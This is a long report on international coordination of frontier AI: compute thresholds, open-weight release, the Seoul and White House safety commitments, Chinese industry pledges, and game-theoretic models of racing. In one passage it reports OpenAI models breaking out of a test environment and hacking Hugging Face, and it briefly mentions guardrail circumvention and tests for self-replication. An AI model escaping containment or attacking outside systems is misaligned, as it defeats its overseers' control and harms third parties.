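# International coordination on frontier AI beyond developers that share a safety culture

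## Frontier AI, its developers and the kinds of rule that can bind them

Frontier AI usually refers to general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A fairly small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. International coordination on frontier AI attempts to hold those companies, and the governments they answer to, to common safeguards or limits. Most of the existing rules began as voluntary promises by a few companies, which do not bind rivals that never made them. Whether any other kind of rule can bind those rivals depends partly on law and diplomacy, and partly on how the models are made, which determines what an outsider can count, withhold or switch off.

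### What makes a model a frontier model

A general-purpose model learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. It consists mostly of numerical values called weights, which training adjusts whenever the model makes a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers run enormous amounts of text and images through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower examples and rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

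Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A chip like Nvidia's H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 10^26 operations would keep one chip busy for almost 8,000 years, or 100,000 chips for about a month. Only a few organisations can assemble that many chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%.

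Legislators like to set thresholds by training compute because a developer can estimate it before a model exists. The European Union places its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest training run uses ten times as much compute as the record from about 17 months earlier, so a fixed threshold soon covers models far behind the frontier.

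A compute threshold can also miss models that it should cover. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when a model is used, more than from size. Outsiders often cannot check how much computing went into training a model either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counted just three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch's estimates as of May 2026. All three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) date from 2025, so the list probably reflects what outsiders could estimate more than what companies had trained. Rule-makers know about the problem. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the threshold, and a California state agency must review the definition every year from 2027.

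Outside legislation, people mostly define the frontier by capability. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 defined it as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of experts, also rejects fixed thresholds, but includes specialised models and the agents built on them. No single definition has become standard, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that some critics regard the term as hype. The capability definition is less precise than a numerical threshold, but it continues to cover the right models as AI advances.

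### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers reach it through a website or an API. The developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because the developer does not release the training data and code.

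A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as central. Tse and colleagues work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, a Chinese developer that releases open weights itself, so they have little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. After release, they write, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what. Malicious users can train away the safeguards and share the altered copy, and a fix reaches only those who install it. The largest models still need serious hardware and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect this danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

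Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, hospitals or ministries can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and countries without a frontier developer depend less on a few foreign firms. However, an international order to withdraw a model works only if the model is closed, and does very little about weights that people in fifty countries have already downloaded. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of such models a shared international interest.

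### Who builds frontier AI, and under which governments

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes frontier AI as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. No general federal safety law covers these companies, but several states have passed laws. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine models before release.

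The Chinese field is more crowded. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, name Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as the companies closing in on the American lead. Commentators disagree about the size of that lead, but they now measure it in weeks or months. Gul counts dozens more developers, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a competitive model in June 2026, trained without any Nvidia hardware. American companies mostly keep their models closed, while China is a major source of open-weight models. Chinese regulators have written targeted rules for generative AI services, for labelling AI-made content and for agents. The number of firms matters for coordination because several dozen fierce competitors could not usefully meet as a group the way three companies could.

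Europe has Mistral, in Paris, but has more influence as a regulator and a market than as a developer. In the Gulf, the Emirati company G42 appears most readily in safety comparisons because it has published a safety framework. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The second label is blunt for France or the Emirates, but it fits the distribution of computing power.

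### Safety culture as something an outsider can observe

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards they require. The developer names a capability in advance, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must add protections before going further. Safety culture is a developer's broader, settled practice of testing for severe risks and delaying or restricting a model when the results warrant it. Outsiders can look for it in a developer's tests, published results, and delayed or restricted releases. An example is Anthropic's decision to restrict the release in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

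Scholars of industrial accidents have long complained that engineers treat safety culture as something to install, like an operating system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes up that complaint and defines safety culture by whether a junior person can legitimately question the plan or refuse to go on. No published policy can guarantee that. Safety engineers also rank organisations on a scale from "pathological", marked by blame and denial, to "generative". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advises auditors to judge whether a company actively looks for hidden failures, as well as whether it has policies.

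Attempts to score developers' risk culture from their documents have found little written evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave eight of twelve developers 10% or lower on risk culture. xAI and Anthropic each scored 50%, but on weak evidence. xAI's score was based partly on a statement that it might survey its employees on future developments in AI, and Anthropic's on periodic training in information security.

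The evidence doesn't support limiting the phrase to Western companies, although it can be read that way. The same evaluation ranked G42 and Anthropic joint first for their commitments to letting staff speak up, and Z.ai has now co-written a risk framework for the kind of release it makes. The British and American governments have also dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, with Britain's AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute. Observable practice is a better test, although outsiders can observe only what a developer lets them see.

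### Kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

The order below runs by legal force. The rank of the people signing is a poor guide to it.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Does it cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The company that made it | Nobody outside the company | Only as far as that company's own models travel |
| Joint industry promise | The companies that signed | Nobody; other signatories and the public can complain | Yes, if foreign companies sign |
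| Political declaration | Governments, as a matter of reputation | Nobody | Yes, but it puts no duty on any developer |
| National law | Developers within the state's jurisdiction, including foreign ones that sell there | That state's regulators and courts | Through the market |
| Export control | Anyone who supplies goods or access under the issuing state's jurisdiction | That state's licensing authority | Yes; foreigners feel it without having agreed to it |
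| Treaty | The states that join | The members, through their own laws at home and pressure on each other abroad | Yes, among members; a holdout stays free |

The first two rows are voluntary commitments, public promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The Seoul commitments are the best-known joint promise, and a Chinese industry alliance has organised a separate one among Chinese companies. Declarations between governments are no more binding on developers. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, but it placed no legal duty on any developer.

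A legislature can make a developer's promise legally binding, as California did in 2025. Under its statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the 10^26 threshold must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm at the revenue floor. The law's weakness is that the company writes its own framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

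European regulators have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). American and Chinese developers can avoid these rules only by staying out of the European market. The Commission's AI Office says it prefers to start with technical discussions, so it is unclear how forcefully it will use its powers.

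Export controls are also national law, but they deserve their own row because one government can use them quickly against people who live elsewhere. The United States began restricting advanced chips bound for China in 2022. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

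Treaties are at the bottom of the table because only they legally bind several governments at once. Not every treaty is demanding. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development. A treaty that capped what its members may train would be more demanding, but so far such treaties exist only as proposals.

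### Three different aims

People who want to "control" frontier AI may want different things. One aim is to get others to adopt safeguards, so that a rival may build whatever it likes as long as it tests the model and protects it properly. European law mostly works this way. A second aim is to prevent someone from having a capability, however careful they are, as denial controls do. A third is to limit everyone, including whoever proposed the limit. Campaigners for global "red lines", things no developer should build or allow, want this.

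These rules differ in what the restricted party can do to get the restriction lifted. A party under a safeguards rule can carry on once it complies, but better safety practice doesn't release it from a denial control. In January 2025, for example, the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips and model weights, with 18 close allies at the top and arms-embargoed states at the bottom. A developer in a lower-tier country could not move up by being more careful. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Under a common limit, the question of getting the restriction lifted hardly arises, because rivals face the same ceiling.

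Confusing these aims does harm because pursuing one can damage another. As Woodward and Rogoyski put it, "coercion invites exit". A government that has just lost access to a technology has a strong reason to build its own, and less reason to trust the country that cut it off when that country proposes shared safeguards.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rule is meant to deny foreigners access or to require safeguards. It restricted access by nationality and cut off even allied governments, which looks like denial. But the reported trigger was a way around the models' guardrails, and foreign users regained the more widely used model on 1 July with tighter guardrails, which looks like a demand for safeguards. The Commerce Department had published no criteria, so foreign users could not determine the order's purpose.

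## Whom the voluntary commitments cover and whom they leave out

Voluntary commitments usually leave less doubt about their purpose than the June order did, because the companies sign a published text. They can still fail if a capable developer never signs (a coverage gap) or if a signatory doesn't keep its promise (a compliance gap). These gaps need different remedies. Stricter auditing might embarrass a signatory that has ignored its promise, but it would do nothing about DeepSeek, which never signed the best-known commitment.

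### What the Seoul signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each participating company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

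Eight numbered paragraphs describe what the companies must do, and the first four matter most. A company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one anyway. If no safeguard is good enough, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

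Suppose a developer has declared it intolerable for a model to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. If its new model can do this and attackers keep getting past the filters, the company must not release the model. Because its commitment also covers development, it may have to stop working on the model too.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and this is the weak point. A company could set them so high that no model ever reaches them and still keep its promise. The text makes this harder by requiring companies to explain each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable risk. However, a company may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, and it decides when that applies.

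The promise to hold back a model does not depend on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or voided their pledges to pause, some citing competitors. The Seoul text lets a company's approach to meeting its commitments "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, but it would be generous to read this as permission to drop a commitment.

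### Who signed and who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments in May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before the Paris summit. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no additions after 7 February 2025.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed and published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
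| Signed and published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Signed and published no framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| Capable developers that never signed | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Meituan, Moonshot AI, Tencent |

The size of the coverage gap depends on which developers count as capable. Seven of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index signed, all but DeepSeek and Alibaba. Of the four Chinese companies closest to the American lead (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), only Z.ai signed. Even a complete list from 2024 would now be out of date, since it would probably not have included Meituan.

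Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that before the Seoul summit the organisers approached several Chinese companies about signing. He doubts that the companies stayed away simply from lack of interest.

The easiest compliance check is whether a signatory published a framework at all. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, keeps a list. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories that had published one and eight that had not. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counts at least twelve companies with frameworks, over half of them announced in 2025. Most of those announced in 2025 must have appeared within weeks of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline prompted some companies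 to publish. It doesn't explain every framework, since Anthropic had published its policy eight months before Seoul.

The number of companies with published safety policies then stopped rising, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted twelve in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published the policies they promised, including all three Chinese signatories. Three companies are too few to support a conclusion about China, and the other five that did not publish are from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

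Little changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai by 3 June. It did not grade the other six, so this report relies on the December 2025 count for them. Z.ai has since come closer than the rest by writing a framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. But that document covers open-weight releases in general, while the Seoul text calls for a company to state its own thresholds and what it will do if it reaches them.

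A company can also publish a framework without meeting all the commitments. xAI signed and published, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The fourth paragraph of the Seoul commitments requires such a procedure. Counting published documents therefore understates the compliance gap. Evidence of better compliance is also limited, since the institute's finding that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework relies on Anthropic's own survey response.

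The count is also becoming a less useful measure of voluntary behaviour, because California's law now covers the largest developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law affects roughly five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. When one of these companies updates its framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it is following its voluntary commitment or complying with the law.

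### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, before the Seoul commitments, the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. No Chinese company took part, and neither did xAI or Mistral, so the coverage gap was even wider than in Seoul.

The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

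*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024.

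The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four points (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

The companies that signed first, in July 2023, also scored higher than those that signed that September, at 69% against 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to what the commitments required. If so, these companies may have been more careful to begin with, and signing may not have changed their behavior.

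Protecting model weights was the weakest area, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure is probably right. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators and that no company did better. The other two companies that scored above zero therefore met at most one indicator each, which makes the total at most 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%.

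Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, but half of them make no audio or image models, so they had little to label. The other half averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they already had a marketing reason to do so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

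A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent but secret protection for its model weights would score zero on weight security, and it might have good reasons for secrecy. Palantir and Salesforce also scored zero on that commitment, although promises about model weights make little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models.

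The scoring could also be too lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The 53% is best understood as the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm at the end of 2024, which is still poor for promises enforced mainly by public embarrassment.

### The Chinese industry's own promises

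In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. None of those five is on the Seoul list. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which takes guidance from China's industry ministry, organised the commitments. Singer argues that this official backing gives them more weight than a private pledge would have. He also notes that most makers of powerful generative models had by then signed one text or the other. The coverage gap therefore looks small for a general promise to test models, but large for the specific promises made in Seoul.

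The two texts overlap most on testing. The Chinese companies pledged to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public", and to keep testing throughout a model's life, including by red-teaming. The signatories of both texts also promise transparency about a model's capabilities and limits. Singer found some identical sentences and thinks the Chinese drafters worked directly from the Seoul text. The drafters added data security requirements and a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which makes sense given how many Chinese developers release their weights.

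The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ on what happens after a bad test result. The Seoul text includes thresholds and a promise to stop. The nearest Chinese equivalent that Zhang and colleagues quote is a pledge to manage vulnerabilities and other risks by "taking timely measures for remediation". A company can keep that pledge by releasing a dangerous model and repairing it later, at least if the model is closed. Singer's economic explanation is that Beijing wanted to be seen to embrace AI after a harsh crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic years, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

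The organisers issued an updated version in July 2025. It calls on signatories to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the first version signed the updated one.

That same month, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that comes much closer to the Seoul commitments. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names the tests developers should use to check for this. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The two organisations also used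 the framework to compare Chinese and foreign models and published the results. But they wrote it as an example for developers, so it closes neither gap until companies adopt it.

### Companies that don't fit the list

The Seoul list only partly separates safety-minded developers from the rest. Signatories have better safeguards than non-signatories on average, but mainly because the three strongest American companies signed. Among the other companies, signatories do not consistently have better safeguards.

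Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had published no framework two years later. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, scoring 0.33 on a scale where a C is worth 2.0. The institute's reviewers also complained that Mistral's leaders play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. The grades average the judgements of seven experts, each free to weigh the evidence differently, so small differences mean little, but no reasonable weighting would make Mistral a model signatory. Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and European law may now bring about changes that the Seoul commitments did not.

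Z.ai failed to publish a framework but later took the kind of precaution a framework is supposed to produce. In August 2026, it announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During the delay, it would test the model, strengthen the safeguards and give access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's chief executive is also the only head of a company in the institute's index to have signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

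That delay is evidence of safety culture, though limited. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that the release depended more on a schedule than on a condition the model had to meet. A published threshold would have let outsiders judge whether two weeks was enough, which matters more when nobody can recall the weights.

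Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. Its score of 0.87 is almost identical to Z.ai's 0.88 and higher than those of two signatories, xAI and Mistral. The reviewers credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with having both a model-level safety team and a company-wide security team. They also gave it an F for risk assessment, so its safeguards are "real" only in relative terms. Other non-signatories also seem to be adding safeguards. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi.

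It is harder to find a leading company that is under strict national law and has promised nothing, because so many Chinese developers have signed something at home. DeepSeek comes fairly close, since it signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024 but not the Seoul text, and was missing from the updated Chinese version. Chinese law imposes duties on it that no Seoul signatory accepted voluntarily. Since 2023, companies have had to register the model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.

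Much of that assessment requires the company to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, with much less on catastrophic risk. A model could in principle pass the assessment and still help someone build a weapon. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F and attributes the marks that Chinese companies did earn largely to regulation.

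Laws can impose more relevant requirements. A new American company that grew past California's thresholds would have to publish a framework on catastrophic risk even if it had never signed a pledge. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but has not published one. A company's signature is therefore a weak guide to its safeguards, and so is the strictness of its national law unless one knows which dangers the law covers.

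### Are Chinese and Western developers converging?

Singer made the optimistic case in January 2025. Companies in both countries had made similar promises in similar words, while their governments had agreed on very little. China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, so he thought a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments might be a step towards joining the original. The industry alliance's earlier work had also fed into binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so promises made through it might become law.

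Singer was only partly right. MiniMax and 01.ai signed the Seoul text a few days before the Paris summit, as he had hoped, but neither published a framework. By October 2025, he was more cautious. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. They also noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of Chinese promises. In their view, the real test is whether Chinese developers keep their promises.

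A reader's comment under the article by Zhang and colleagues calls it misleading. The reader argues that companies had naturally not signed the second round yet because it was only a plan for future work, but this is hard to reconcile with the five new signatures the article reports. The reader also says that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they carried out the first commitments. That may well be true, but these disclosures are the companies' own accounts of a different promise and don't affect the finding about Seoul.

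Independent evidence about Chinese practice is thin. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published results from risk evaluations, as Zhang and colleagues report. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities but has not released the findings. In 2025, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. Outsiders therefore mostly cannot connect a bad result to a company and ask what it did next.

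The convergence view is best supported on testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory studies many of the same dangers as British and American evaluators and uses software from Britain's AI Security Institute to run its tests. Z.ai's staged release suggests that some of this testing is influencing commercial decisions. The evidence points against convergence on the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Most Chinese developers never made that promise, and the leading American companies have been loosening theirs.

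## Why one developer's restraint depends on what the others do

Companies that loosen a promise to hold back a dangerous model often point to their competitors. They are describing a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. The argument has four steps:

1. Safeguards cost time or money.
2. The total risk depends on every capable developer, so no developer can make the world safe by itself.
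3. A developer that waits until its safeguards are ready loses ground to those that don't wait.
4. Promises that a developer makes alone are therefore unstable, and the developers outside them set the pace.

Many people inside the companies accept this argument. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that no lab can realistically slow down alone. But the argument is also convenient for companies that would rather not slow down, and every step in it has weak points.

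### How well the steps hold up

OpenAI has given some unusually concrete figures on how much time and computing safeguards take. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

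Many safeguards are cheaper than that, and an accident can cost more than preventing it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, alone and at reasonable cost. But protection gets harder as models improve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to secure model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. The claim about cost is therefore weak for today's filters but much stronger for the safeguards later models may need.

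A developer in fifth place can add to total risk even if defenders already have better models by the time its model arrives, because an attacker who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough and has no filters. The leaders therefore may not be able to remove most of the danger themselves. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind accepts this reasoning for certain safeguards, which it says protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The reasoning applies less well to accidents, because a developer that keeps its own model under control removes one source of danger, whatever its rivals do.

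A developer that is ahead has some room to wait without losing its lead. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the limit at the size of the American lead over Chinese projects. There is also some evidence of rushing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, although automated testing could explain part of that.

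A loss for one company is also not necessarily a loss for the world. Anthropic argues that if careful developers fall behind, they lose their ability to do safety research and the least careful ones set the pace. This argument justifies racing only if the company stays more careful than its rivals while it races. If it drops its safeguards to keep up with a reckless competitor, it becomes another reckless competitor to everyone else. Anthropic replies that it wants to prepare for a situation that "has not yet arisen" but looks likely.

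Some developers have moved first, and others have followed. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. OpenAI also paused in 2026 without waiting for others. But publishing a policy takes little sacrifice, and OpenAI paused just after an embarrassing breach and continued its other research and product work. The record therefore supports only a narrower version of the claim that promises of restraint are unstable. A developer can keep up restraint alone when it gives up little, but nobody has yet tested larger sacrifices for long.

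### A worked example with three developers

A hypothetical example shows how much an outsider matters. Each of three developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it uses safeguards and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is one minus the product of their chances of avoiding a catastrophe. If one developer refuses safeguards and the other two use them, the total is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90), or 11.8%.

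| Developers without safeguards | Independent risks | Risks that overlap completely | Risks that never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1% | 3% |
| One | 11.8% | 10% | 12% |
| Two | 19.8% | 10% | 21% |
| All three | 27.1% | 10% | 30% |

If the developers' risks are independent, two careful developers cut the total risk from 27.1% to 11.8%. The outsider causes most of the remaining risk. Without the outsider, the total would be 2.0%.

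In this example, unilateral restraint achieves more than the companies' argument suggests. A developer that adopts safeguards while both rivals refuse them lowers the total risk by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points if both rivals already use safeguards. Acting alone therefore achieves more than four-fifths as much as acting last. Restraint would be pointless only if it made the rivals more dangerous, perhaps because the careful developer lost its influence over them. Each rival's risk would have to rise from 10% to more than 14.2% to cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured how much one developer's restraint actually changes the risk from its rivals.

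If the risks instead overlap completely, a less safe developer would cause a catastrophe in any circumstances in which a safer one would, so the total risk equals the highest single risk. It rises from 1% to 10% as soon as one developer refuses safeguards, and the other two cannot lower it by being careful. Misuse risks can overlap in this way, because a terrorist can turn to the third model if the other two refuse to help. The risks of developers losing control of their own models are probably closer to independent, although companies that train their models in similar ways could share a flaw.

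### Racing to the precipice

The example treats each developer's level of care as fixed, but developers in a race take each other into account when choosing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a deliberately simple model of that choice.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

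A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill counts for much more than skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that fraction is 1 or more, the equilibrium is total safety.

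More teams therefore mean less safety, because a team that rarely wins risks little by cutting corners. Putting µ = 2 and *e* = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

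Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, ignorance of teams' capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge and is often much safer. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leading team is therefore less careful when its lead is short or its rivals are more hostile. Amodei made much the same point in his remark about the American lead. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little.

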